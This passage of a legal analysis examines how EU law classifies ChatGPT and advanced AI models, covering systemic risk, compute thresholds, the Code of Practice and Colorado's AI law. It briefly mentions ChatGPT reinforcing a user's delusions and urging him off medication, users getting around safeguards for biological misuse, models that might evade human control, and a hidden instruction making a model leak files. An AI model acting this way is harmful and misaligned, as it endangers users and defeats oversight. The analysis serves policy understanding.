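The Commission's reading is more convincing than its critics' for answers that draw on a live search. It would be much weaker for answers that ChatGPT writes from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse defend extending it to those answers too, because a model's parameters work somewhat like an index of the web. But on that view a chatbot with no internet connection would be a search engine, and the requirement to search "all websites" would mean very little. The Commission did not extend its reading that far. When Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi wrote in February 2026, no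 court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

Classifying ChatGPT as an intermediary might also affect OpenAI's liability, because the same Act shields intermediaries from liability for other people's content. The shield should not protect OpenAI for text its model writes, since it covers information that users supply. Lorente and Gardhouse leave open whether the shield still makes sense for systems that produce their own output. Walter Wheeler Cook's warning about legal words applies here, since "intermediary" could reasonably include ChatGPT when the question is who must assess risks and exclude it when the question is who can be sued.

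### How much of ChatGPT the duties cover

The 159.1 million people counted had used ChatGPT's search. Vermeulen and Lemoine say they are only some of ChatGPT's EU users, because much of what people do with it, such as drafting a letter or talking through a problem, need not involve the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46 percent of queries. The choice to search is often automatic, which makes it hard for users to know when the legal definition applies.

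The Commission's designation names ChatGPT as a whole, which Bassini observes leaves open whether the Commission will apply the duties to everything ChatGPT does or only to the parts that resemble a search engine. Earlier cases suggest some caution about assuming that the duties cover everything. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging, and it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers.

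Article 34 may offer a way around the problem, because it also requires the company to examine "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may qualify as one. For safety, this question matters more than the dispute over the word "search". Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* investigation into how ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine. Such harm develops over long conversations. Bassini expects the Commission will be able to require protections inside the application, including emergency mechanisms for users at immediate risk. These would do little good if they worked only during web searches.

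Some of the other duties need adapting for a chatbot. Designated companies must offer at least one version of their recommendation system that does not profile the user. Bassini points out that nobody has yet settled what counts as a recommendation system in a service that adapts its answers to earlier conversations. The duty to keep an advertising archive is easier to apply. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, and at first chose them by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device.

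### Which AI harms the assessment reaches

The table applies the Act to harms that people fear from advanced AI. It assumes that the chat function counts as a related system. Otherwise, the first three answers hold only for conversations in which ChatGPT searches the web.

| Possible harm | Does OpenAI's risk assessment have to cover it? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT gives millions of voters false information about an election | Yes, as a risk to elections and civic discourse |
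| ChatGPT encourages a teenager's self-harm | Yes, as a risk to minors and to mental well-being |
| ChatGPT helps someone plan a biological attack | Arguably, as a risk to public security |
| A criminal misuses the same model through another company's app | Almost certainly not, because the app is a different service |
| A model that OpenAI uses only inside the company causes damage | No, because it is not a service to the public |
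| A powerful model with 200 business customers helps break into a hospital | No, because the service is far below 45 million users |
| Thieves copy a model and use it themselves | No, because the harm does not come from OpenAI's service |

Lorente and Gardhouse place the use of ChatGPT for a biological attack under public security, citing evidence that users can still get around its safeguards. If the Commission agrees, it could demand to know how OpenAI tests for such misuse and could fine the company for a careless answer. The duty to assess important new features before launch would then be valuable, since it applies before the harm happens. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects this duty to be harder for AI companies to meet than for older platforms, because models change quickly and there is little guidance.

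But user numbers are no better a guide to that danger than to hacking, and the Act covers the risk only because a very popular product runs on very capable models. If OpenAI retrained a model to make ChatGPT safer, customers who used the same model through OpenAI's programming interface might also benefit, though the Digital Services Act would not require the company to give them the safer version.

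The threshold also misses services that pose harms on the Act's own list. Lorente and Gardhouse illustrate the danger to minors with a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. The Commission has not designated Character.AI. A chatbot can harm a child in a private conversation however few other people use it, whereas an election rumour needs an audience to do damage. Counting users still makes some sense, since a service with more children on it will probably harm more of them, but it does not protect children on a smaller service that is much more harmful.

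Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, came under the Digital Services Act because it runs inside X, which the Commission had already designated. The Commission could therefore open an investigation into Grok in January 2026 without deciding whether a chatbot is a search engine. As a result, a chatbot with few users of its own can face the full set of duties if its owner puts it inside a large social network, while a similarly small and equally capable competitor with its own website does not.

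### The category in the AI Act

When a company builds an AI model into a designated platform or search engine, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act may both apply to the same risk. To prevent duplicate work, recital 118 of the AI Act provides that regulators should presume the company has met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, because the model is subject to risk management under the Digital Services Act. The presumption does not apply if significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

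Read broadly, the presumption would let a test about content replace one about dangerous abilities. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and to protect the model against theft. A yearly assessment of ChatGPT's effects on elections and minors does neither. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* says that the duties under the two laws do not match neatly. The word "corresponding" and the exception for uncovered risks should keep the presumption narrow, and it could at most apply to a model's use inside the designated service. The presumption also appears in a recital, not in the AI Act's articles, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create rules of their own. Still, a company could cite the recital to argue that it has done enough.

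A more recent law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), uses the category to decide who enforces the AI Act. It adds Article 75(1)(b) to the Act, which gives the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, exclusive power to enforce the Act for AI systems that "constitute or that are integrated into" a designated platform or search engine. The legislators adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026. It was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The AI Office's exclusive power began on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

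The cross-reference is dynamic in practice, since each new designation under the Digital Services Act also moves AI supervision to Brussels. It changed little for ChatGPT, because point (a) of the same paragraph already covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for uses such as critical infrastructure and the courts. Point (b) matters more where a designated platform uses another company's model. If the fashion retailer Zalando built a shopping assistant on such a model, the AI Office, rather than a German authority, would supervise the assistant.

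Borrowing a category is less harmful here than it would be for deciding who must run safety checks, because a mistake only changes which office handles a case. The legislators also cited these services' "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms", which is close to the reasoning behind the original threshold.

The accompanying recital is more troubling. It makes the assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act the "first point of entry" for judging AI in designated services, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. It also lets officials use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an audit of ChatGPT turned up evidence that OpenAI had broken the AI Act, the AI Office could not rely on the audit without OpenAI's consent and would have to gather the evidence again with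 its own powers.

### The category in the Media Freedom Act

Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, restricts how very large online platforms, but not very large online search engines, can remove news organisations' work. A news organisation can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent and subject to recognised professional standards, and that a human reviews any AI-generated content it publishes. Before the platform removes or restricts that organisation's content for breaking its terms of service, it must give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. The protection does not apply when the platform acts against illegal content or carries out its duties on minors and systemic risk.

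The borrowed category fits the Media Freedom Act well, because the Act addresses one way very large services can shape public debate. When a platform that reaches a tenth of the population removes a newspaper's report, many readers may never see it, whereas removal by a small forum has much less effect on what the public knows. The duty also suits companies that make decisions about other people's content.

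Article 18 does not apply to ChatGPT, because it covers designated platforms but not designated search engines. Publishers' main complaint about chatbots is that people will read the summary and never visit the site, rather than that content will be removed. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi cite a Reuters Institute finding that publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43 percent over three years. For that problem, publishers have to rely on the Digital Services Act itself, which lists media pluralism among the risks OpenAI must assess. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that researchers will be able to request data on how ChatGPT selects and cites its sources, as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already trying to do with the AI summaries in Google Search.

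## Systemic risk: from banking to platforms to general-purpose AI models

OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT for "systemic risk", and the AI Act's strictest rules for AI models use the same term. Financial regulators had given it a specific meaning more than a decade before EU legislators applied it to online platforms and then to general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. The legislators changed what the term refers to each time.

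### Banks whose failure would spread

Banks lend to one another and handle one another's payments, so a bank that cannot pay its debts leaves other banks with losses. Lenders who cannot tell which banks are still sound may then stop lending to all of them, and businesses lose access to credit. A crisis of this kind began in August 2007. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, asked for guidance on identifying the institutions that could set off another.

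Staff of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators) wrote *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. If share prices collapse and people spend less because they feel poorer, the economy may suffer badly, but the collapse is not systemic unless it also disrupts a financial service such as lending.

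The guidance proposed judging an institution by its size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. A firm that settles trades for others can be small and still indispensable. The guidance also warned that a sharp line between systemic and other institutions could miss threats, because an institution's importance changes with the state of the economy. It added that very specific criteria could tempt firms to game them.

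The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international standards, turned these ideas into a score. Its *Global systemically important banks* describes five categories, each worth 20 percent: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, supervisors score a bank by its share of the total for a sample of large banks, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. If it also scored 250 for interconnectedness, 100 for substitutability, 150 for complexity and 200 for cross-border activity, its overall score would be the average, 200.

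Any bank that scores 130 or more is a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The requirement rises in steps and is 1 percent for scores from 130 to 229, which would include the bank in the example, and 3.5 percent for scores from 530 to 629, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026).

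The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A well-run bank with a high score must still hold the extra capital, which makes its failure even less likely. Supervisors can use their judgement to depart from the score only in exceptional cases and on grounds of impact.

### Platforms: large effects without a system

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act lists systemic risks, from illegal content to threats to public security, without defining "systemic". None of these harms has to spread from one platform to another, and most do not begin with a failure. For example, a video service that recommends extreme diets to teenagers may be working as its designers intended.

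Amazon relied on the banking meaning of systemic risk to contest its designation under the Digital Services Act. It argued that banks form an interconnected global system, whereas online marketplaces do not depend on one another, so problems at one cannot spread to the rest. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), the General Court rejected this argument in a single paragraph, reasoning that the Act addresses risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that a marketplace can pose such risks without belonging to any system. Amazon has appealed (Tar, 2026, *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*).

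The judgment also records why legislators relied on user numbers alone. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria for a platform's effects on society and the economy, but concluded that judging platforms case by case would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Bank supervisors avoid much of this trouble because large banks report the same 13 indicators every year, whereas nobody collects comparable figures on platforms' effects on elections or teenagers' health.

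Legal scholars disagree about how much of the banking idea survives. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reads the judgment as separating the Act's concept of systemic risk from the banking one. On this reading, "systemic" describes a risk's scale and impact, and connections between companies matter only if they increase either. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, replies that the Court rejected only one use of the comparison with banking, and that the Act still resembles banking supervision because it singles out the largest companies, requires them to act before harm occurs, and leaves the legislature wide discretion over how heavy the duties are.

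Stanescu's comparison holds for the duties and the style of supervision, but not for the harm, since Stanescu accepts that platforms need not be interconnected to pose systemic risk. The Digital Services Act therefore borrowed the term "systemic risk" and much of the method of supervision from financial regulation, but applied the term to a different kind of harm.

The two scholars also disagree about whether Article 34's list is complete. Palumbo infers from the Court's wording that it is, while Stanescu thinks the Court left the question open. This matters for AI because, if the list is complete, a company whose chatbot runs on a model that might evade human control has to assess that danger only as far as it fits under a heading such as public security. However, *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the headings as "broad and ambiguous" enough to cover a huge range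 of policy issues, and the companies are the first to decide what they mean.

### The definition in the AI Act

The AI Act does define the term. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, and two further conditions apply:

- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
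- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the companies that build products on a model and the people who use those products.

High-impact capabilities are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

Each older meaning has left a trace. The list of harms resembles Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, and "reach" is what that Act measures. The words about the value chain come closest to financial contagion, and recital 110 mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. The emphasis on the EU market probably reflects the AI Act's main legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise the internal market.

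Article 51 classifies models by a new criterion, capability. A model enters the top tier if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk, much as a company above the gatekeeper thresholds can contest its designation. The Commission can amend the training threshold.

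Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while a model learns. Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the main case for using this number. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if misused. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and the companies that rent out the chips can help verify it. Compute is also harder to game than most measures, because a developer who cuts it to stay under the threshold usually gets a weaker model. This partly answers the 2009 warning about firms gaming precise criteria.

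The same paper calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The number of models above the threshold is also growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

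### The other criteria, and a familiar number

When the Commission decides whether a model below the threshold belongs in the top tier, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the compute used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
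- results on tests of ability, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- high impact on the EU market because of reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The figure of 10,000 business users matches the one in the Digital Markets Act, but the legislative record does not explain why. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament added that chapter later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. The recitals of the final text mention business users as a criterion but give no reason for the number. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that the drafters borrowed it from the Digital Markets Act.

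If the AI Act's drafters did borrow the business-user threshold from competition law, they applied it to a different kind of user. In competition law, business users are companies that depend on a platform to reach their own customers, so a large number of them suggests that the platform has bargaining power. In the AI Act, they are the model's customers. Ten thousand firms might use a model to summarise meetings without depending on it, and could change supplier within a week.

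The borrowed figure does limited harm because it is only one of seven considerations, and the Commission uses it only when deciding on an individual model. It cannot put a model in the top tier by itself. A user threshold would miss the imaginary hacking model with 200 customers, but that model would be in the top tier automatically if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

### The Code of Practice

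The definition in Article 3(65) leaves a developer with little idea of what to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed for the Commission in July 2025, gives a concrete answer. Signing is voluntary, and a developer who does not sign must show compliance some other way. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the top tier, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

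- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** a model makes attacks or accidents easier, for example by helping people who lack expertise to produce a weapon.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

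Only manipulation closely resembles the harms that Article 34 covers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code describes features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Some, such as a risk's tendency to set off other risks, would be familiar to a bank supervisor. Another is that a small number of people or events can cause the harm, whereas the Digital Services Act treats a risk as systemic because so many people use the service.

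The choice of four risks was contested. The first draft also listed large-scale discrimination, which the drafters later removed from the compulsory list. The Commission still describes the duties more broadly. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), it summarised the risks that the most advanced developers must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. A developer who tested only for the four named risks would probably be taking a chance, especially since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine model developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

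The Code also requires developers to divide responsibility for risk much as banks commonly do, so that the people who take a risk are not the only ones who check it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that developers must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report traces these rules to good practice in other safety-critical industries. The structure should suit AI developers too, because a team with a release deadline has the same conflict of interest as a trader with a bonus, even if the harms differ.

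### What counts towards 10^25

The threshold is exact only if developers agree on what to count. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model's abilities before release, including pre-training (the long initial run on a very large body of data), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model). The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow this approach. Developers can calculate the total from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the model's design and the amount of data. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent. It expects an estimate before the main training run begins, so a developer should know early whether the model will fall in the top tier.

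Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Leaving it out would also spare regulators from remeasuring a model after each adjustment. The Commission's broader count is safer if developers shift more of their training into later stages, as they have with models trained to reason step by step. If only pre-training counted, a developer could move work into those later stages and stay below the threshold with an equally capable model.

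Modified models need a separate rule, since thousands of companies adapt models that others built. The guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the model's new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a top-tier model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^25 operations for the modification. If it cannot find the original figure, it uses a third of the 10^25 threshold for that tier instead.

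The rule spares small firms a full safety assessment when they have only taught a model the vocabulary of insurance claims, but it works poorly for dangerous specialisation. A firm that spends 14 percent of the original compute on training a model to find and exploit software flaws stays far below the one-third threshold and takes on none of the top-tier duties. The original developer remains responsible for assessing only the original model. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. The compute used in a modification is therefore a weak proxy for how much the modification changes the danger. Testing the modified model's hacking skill would be more informative, though it would cost more and could happen only after the modification was finished.

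### One term, three meanings

"Systemic risk" means very different things in banking, platform and AI regulation. For a bank, it is the risk of a failure that spreads to other firms. For a social network, it is the risk of harmful effects on a large audience, and for an AI company, it is the risk from what its model enables people to do or might do itself. OpenAI has to use two of these meanings for ChatGPT. The shared term makes it easier to assume that an assessment under one law will satisfy another, which is the weakness of the presumption in recital 118 of the AI Act.

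The word "reach" in Article 3(65) attracts a more specific criticism. Like the hacking model, a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous however few customers it has. Critics can fairly object that a definition written around the market and the value chain describes that danger badly. Even if the disease spread through the population, a single attack would not spread through the value chain in any ordinary sense. In practice, the Code removes most of the doubt by naming biological weapons as a systemic risk. But the Code is voluntary, and a developer disputing a fine could still rely on the Act's wording.

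The word "systemic" has a reasonable defence. Heim and Koessler point out that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage. They suggest that regulators might eventually combine compute with user numbers to catch the most widely used models. Reach is a good measure of how many people a faulty model would affect. But the definition treats reach and harmful effects as alternatives, so a model can qualify without a large audience.

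Defenders of the vague term can point to a precedent in banking. In 2009 most G20 members had no formal definition of systemic importance, and the IMF, BIS and FSB thought a rigid one could do harm. The AI Act's drafters had even less experience to draw on than financial regulators did. An open definition allowed the Code to add detail in 2025 without new legislation, and that detail can be revised as models change.

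The drawbacks of a flexible category depend on who interprets it. Supervisors calculate the bank scores from published data and can overrule them. Under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, the company writes the first assessment of its own risks. The Code's compulsory list considerably narrows the company's discretion over the four risks that most worry safety researchers, but leaves it largely intact for other risks.

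### Would a bank-style score work for AI?

The AI Act uses finance's term "systemic risk", but finance's method of measuring that risk might be more useful. For each category in the bank score, the table gives the nearest equivalent for AI models.

| Category for banks | Possible equivalent for an AI model | What it would help regulators find |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Training compute or amount of use, compared with other models | Roughly, the most capable or most used models |
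| Interconnectedness | The products and essential services that depend on the model | Models whose faults would affect many organisations at once |
| Substitutability | How quickly customers could move to another model | Models whose withdrawal would do the most damage |
| Complexity | No agreed measure | Very little at present |
| Cross-border activity | Use in different countries | Very little, because most leading models are available in many countries |

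Interconnectedness is the most promising. If attackers discovered a hidden instruction that made a model hand over confidential files, and 20,000 companies had built that model into their products, all of them would become vulnerable on the same day. Some may not know which model their supplier uses. Such a failure spreads, and it is closer to the 2009 definition than anything in Article 34. Annex XIII's count of business users captures some of this interconnectedness, but it gives a florist and an electricity company the same weight.

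A proper score for systemic risk would need regular reports on which hospitals, banks and power grids rely on which models. Bank supervisors can measure connections between financial firms in euros, by what the firms owe one another. Dependence on an AI model has no comparable unit, so a regulator would have to start with a cruder measure, such as the number of essential services that would stop within a day if the model became unavailable.

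The hacking model with 200 customers would score close to zero on this measure, although the harm from an attack travels through the victim's connections rather than the developer's. Averaging would make the problem worse, because a bank that scored 500 in one category and zero in the other four would score 100 overall, below the cut-off of 130. That may be sensible for banks, since the categories describe different sides of the same danger. For AI, an extreme result for biological weapons should be enough to trigger the strictest duties, however few companies use the model. Regulators would do better to score dependence and dangerous abilities separately and act on whichever is higher.

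Relative scoring also only partly suits AI models. Because each bank's score is its share of a total, the list stays short even as the financial system grows. Kumar and Manning find that a similar approach would keep the number of AI models manageable. If the law covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But a bank becomes less important when its share of the market shrinks, while a model that can help a novice make a weapon keeps that ability after a stronger model appears. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has the same flaw, because it compares each model with the best models of its time.

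Another feature of the banking method would transfer better. Supervisors judge the damage a bank's failure would cause regardless of how well the bank is managed. AI regulators could likewise classify a model by what it could do if its safeguards failed, and consider the safeguards only when judging whether the developer has met its duties. Developers could not then leave the top tier by promising better safeguards.

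The other feature is that requirements rise in steps. The Basel Committee requires more capital as a bank's score rises, and it will add new steps above the highest one if a bank outgrows it, so that becoming more important always means holding more capital. The AI Act puts a model trained with just over 10^25 operations in the same tier as one trained with a hundred times as many. The Code lets developers adjust their effort to the risk, but the Act has no higher step for a model that tests show could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish.

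## High-risk AI system: from product safety to the EU AI Act and Colorado

The rules for the top tier of models are only a small part of the AI Act. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished tools that people use, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Act bans a few practices outright, and the strictest of its other rules for systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". This category comes from the product safety laws that keep dangerous lifts, toys and pacemakers off the European market. In 2024 Colorado's legislators borrowed the label for a law about discrimination.

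### How the EU checks products before sale

EU product laws have followed the same pattern since 1985. Legislators write broad safety requirements, for example that a lift must not fall if a cable fails, and standards bodies work out the engineering detail. A manufacturer who follows the official standards gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat the product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer assesses the product, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on it. In 2008 the EU turned this method into a common template, the New Legislative Framework.

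More hazardous products need more checking. EU law sorts medical devices into four classes. A company that makes ordinary wheelchairs, which are in the lowest class, can certify them itself. Pacemakers are in the highest class, so an independent organisation approved by a national government, called a "notified body", must examine the design before sale.

This method suits hazards in the object itself. Engineers can load a lift cable until it snaps, and every cable from the same production line should behave much like the one they tested.

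### The two annexes

Article 6 of the AI Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. Under the first, a system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of the existing EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. Software that reads heart scans for a hospital would usually qualify, while a film recommendation feature in a television would not.

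The other route to high-risk status depends on Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. These uses include filtering applications and evaluating candidates in employment, and judging whether someone is creditworthy in essential services.

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on the use intended by its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A provider can keep a system out of the high-risk class by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, that is, evaluate them by automatically processing their personal data.

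According to the Act's recitals, the drafters wanted the AI rules for products to fit into checks that manufacturers already undergo, so that a medical device maker would not have to prove a device's safety twice. They chose the uses in Annex III by weighing how severe the harm could be and how likely it was. They included hiring software because it can affect people's careers and livelihoods and can repeat past discrimination against women, older people, disabled people and others.

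Providers assess their own Annex III systems without the outside check, except for some biometric systems. The drafters explain in one recital that professional certifiers have experience with product safety and that stand-alone systems pose risks of a different nature. The drafters therefore knew that the borrowed procedure fitted these harms less well, and they left out its most demanding step for most of these systems.

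### What a test before sale can find

Critics of the Act see a more fundamental mismatch between product safety law and AI. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued in 2022 that AI is neither a product nor a one-off service, because several companies shape it over its life and its effects differ from one setting to another. In 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the private bodies that write the standards have little experience with fundamental rights. Choosing an acceptable difference between men's and women's success rates is a political decision, unlike the engineering decision of how much weight a cable should hold.

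Discrimination is also hard to test for in advance because it depends on who applies. Suppose a hiring tool rejects everyone with a career gap and accepts half of the remaining applicants. The developer tests it on a pool in which 2 percent of the men and of the women have gaps, and it accepts 49 percent of each. A hospital then uses the unchanged tool to recruit nurses. Among its applicants, 30 percent of the women and 5 percent of the men have gaps, so the tool accepts 35 percent of the women and 47.5 percent of the men.

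The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, since a developer cannot test a model for uses that nobody has thought of yet.

Testing before sale still finds some bias. If a company trained its tool on ten years of decisions by managers who mostly hired men, a check of the training data would probably reveal the bias, and the Act requires such checks. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents, and it places duties on the organisations that use them. Medicines regulators also monitor drugs after sale, because some side effects appear only after millions of people have taken a drug. The criticism therefore applies more strongly to relying on the assessment before sale than to the Act's rules as a whole.

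### The 2026 delay

The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products regulated under Annex I, but the standards were not ready. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start date to the availability of standards and other support, up to a final deadline. The Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to both Cuatrecasas and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report explains that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish.

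The amending regulation also took machinery out of most of the AI Act. An online commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, attributes this to the legislators' concern that the Act might overlap with the machinery regulation. They moved machinery to a section of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and told the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements for factory robots will therefore be in product safety law, from which the AI Act's drafters took the high-risk category.

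### Colorado's version

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI law on 17 May 2024, four days before the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines a high-risk system as one that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". Such a decision significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

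Some of Colorado's wording closely follows the EU's. Both laws define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. Both exempt a system intended for "a narrow procedural task" and one that detects "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns" without replacing human judgement. Colorado's law has no counterpart to Annex I. Colorado exempted many systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had already approved, whereas the EU treats the need for outside approval as a reason to classify a product as high-risk.

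The table compares the two laws with the one that Colorado adopted in 2026 to replace its first attempt.

| | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A regulated product that needs an outside check, or a use listed in Annex III | A system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision |
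| Harm | Damage to health, safety or fundamental rights | Unlawful discrimination | No single harm; the duties concern openness and redress |
| Check before sale | Assessment, declaration and CE mark | None by an official or outside body | None by an official or outside body |
| Developer's duties | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight, meet accuracy requirements | Take reasonable care against discrimination, document the system, report discrimination within 90 days | Document the system and give notice of important updates |
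| Duties of the organisation using it | Follow instructions, assign human oversight, monitor | Take reasonable care, run a risk programme, assess impact every year | Notify people and keep records for three years |
| Rights of the person affected | Notice and an explanation of the AI's role | Notice, reasons, correction of data, appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |

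Colorado's first law differed most from the EU AI Act in the harms it covered. A provider in the EU must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado's duty of care covered only "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", which the law defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race, sex or disability. A developer could therefore satisfy the duty of care even if its high-risk system was dangerous, as long as the danger was the same for everyone.

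Colorado also adapted the EU's use of standards. Manufacturers in the EU use standards to show that a product is fit to sell. In Colorado, a company that discovered and corrected a violation itself had a defence if it followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This helped the company only after the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, had brought a case.

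The category suits its own aim reasonably well. Discrimination does harm through decisions such as hiring and lending, so a trigger based on the decision tracks that harm much more closely than one based on user numbers or computing power would. However, "high-risk" was a misleading name for systems that might discriminate.

### Why Colorado replaced it

The law never took effect in its original form. Governor Polis signed it with reservations and told legislators that, unlike most discrimination law, it regulated results regardless of intent. An attempt to amend it failed in the spring of 2025. In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024).

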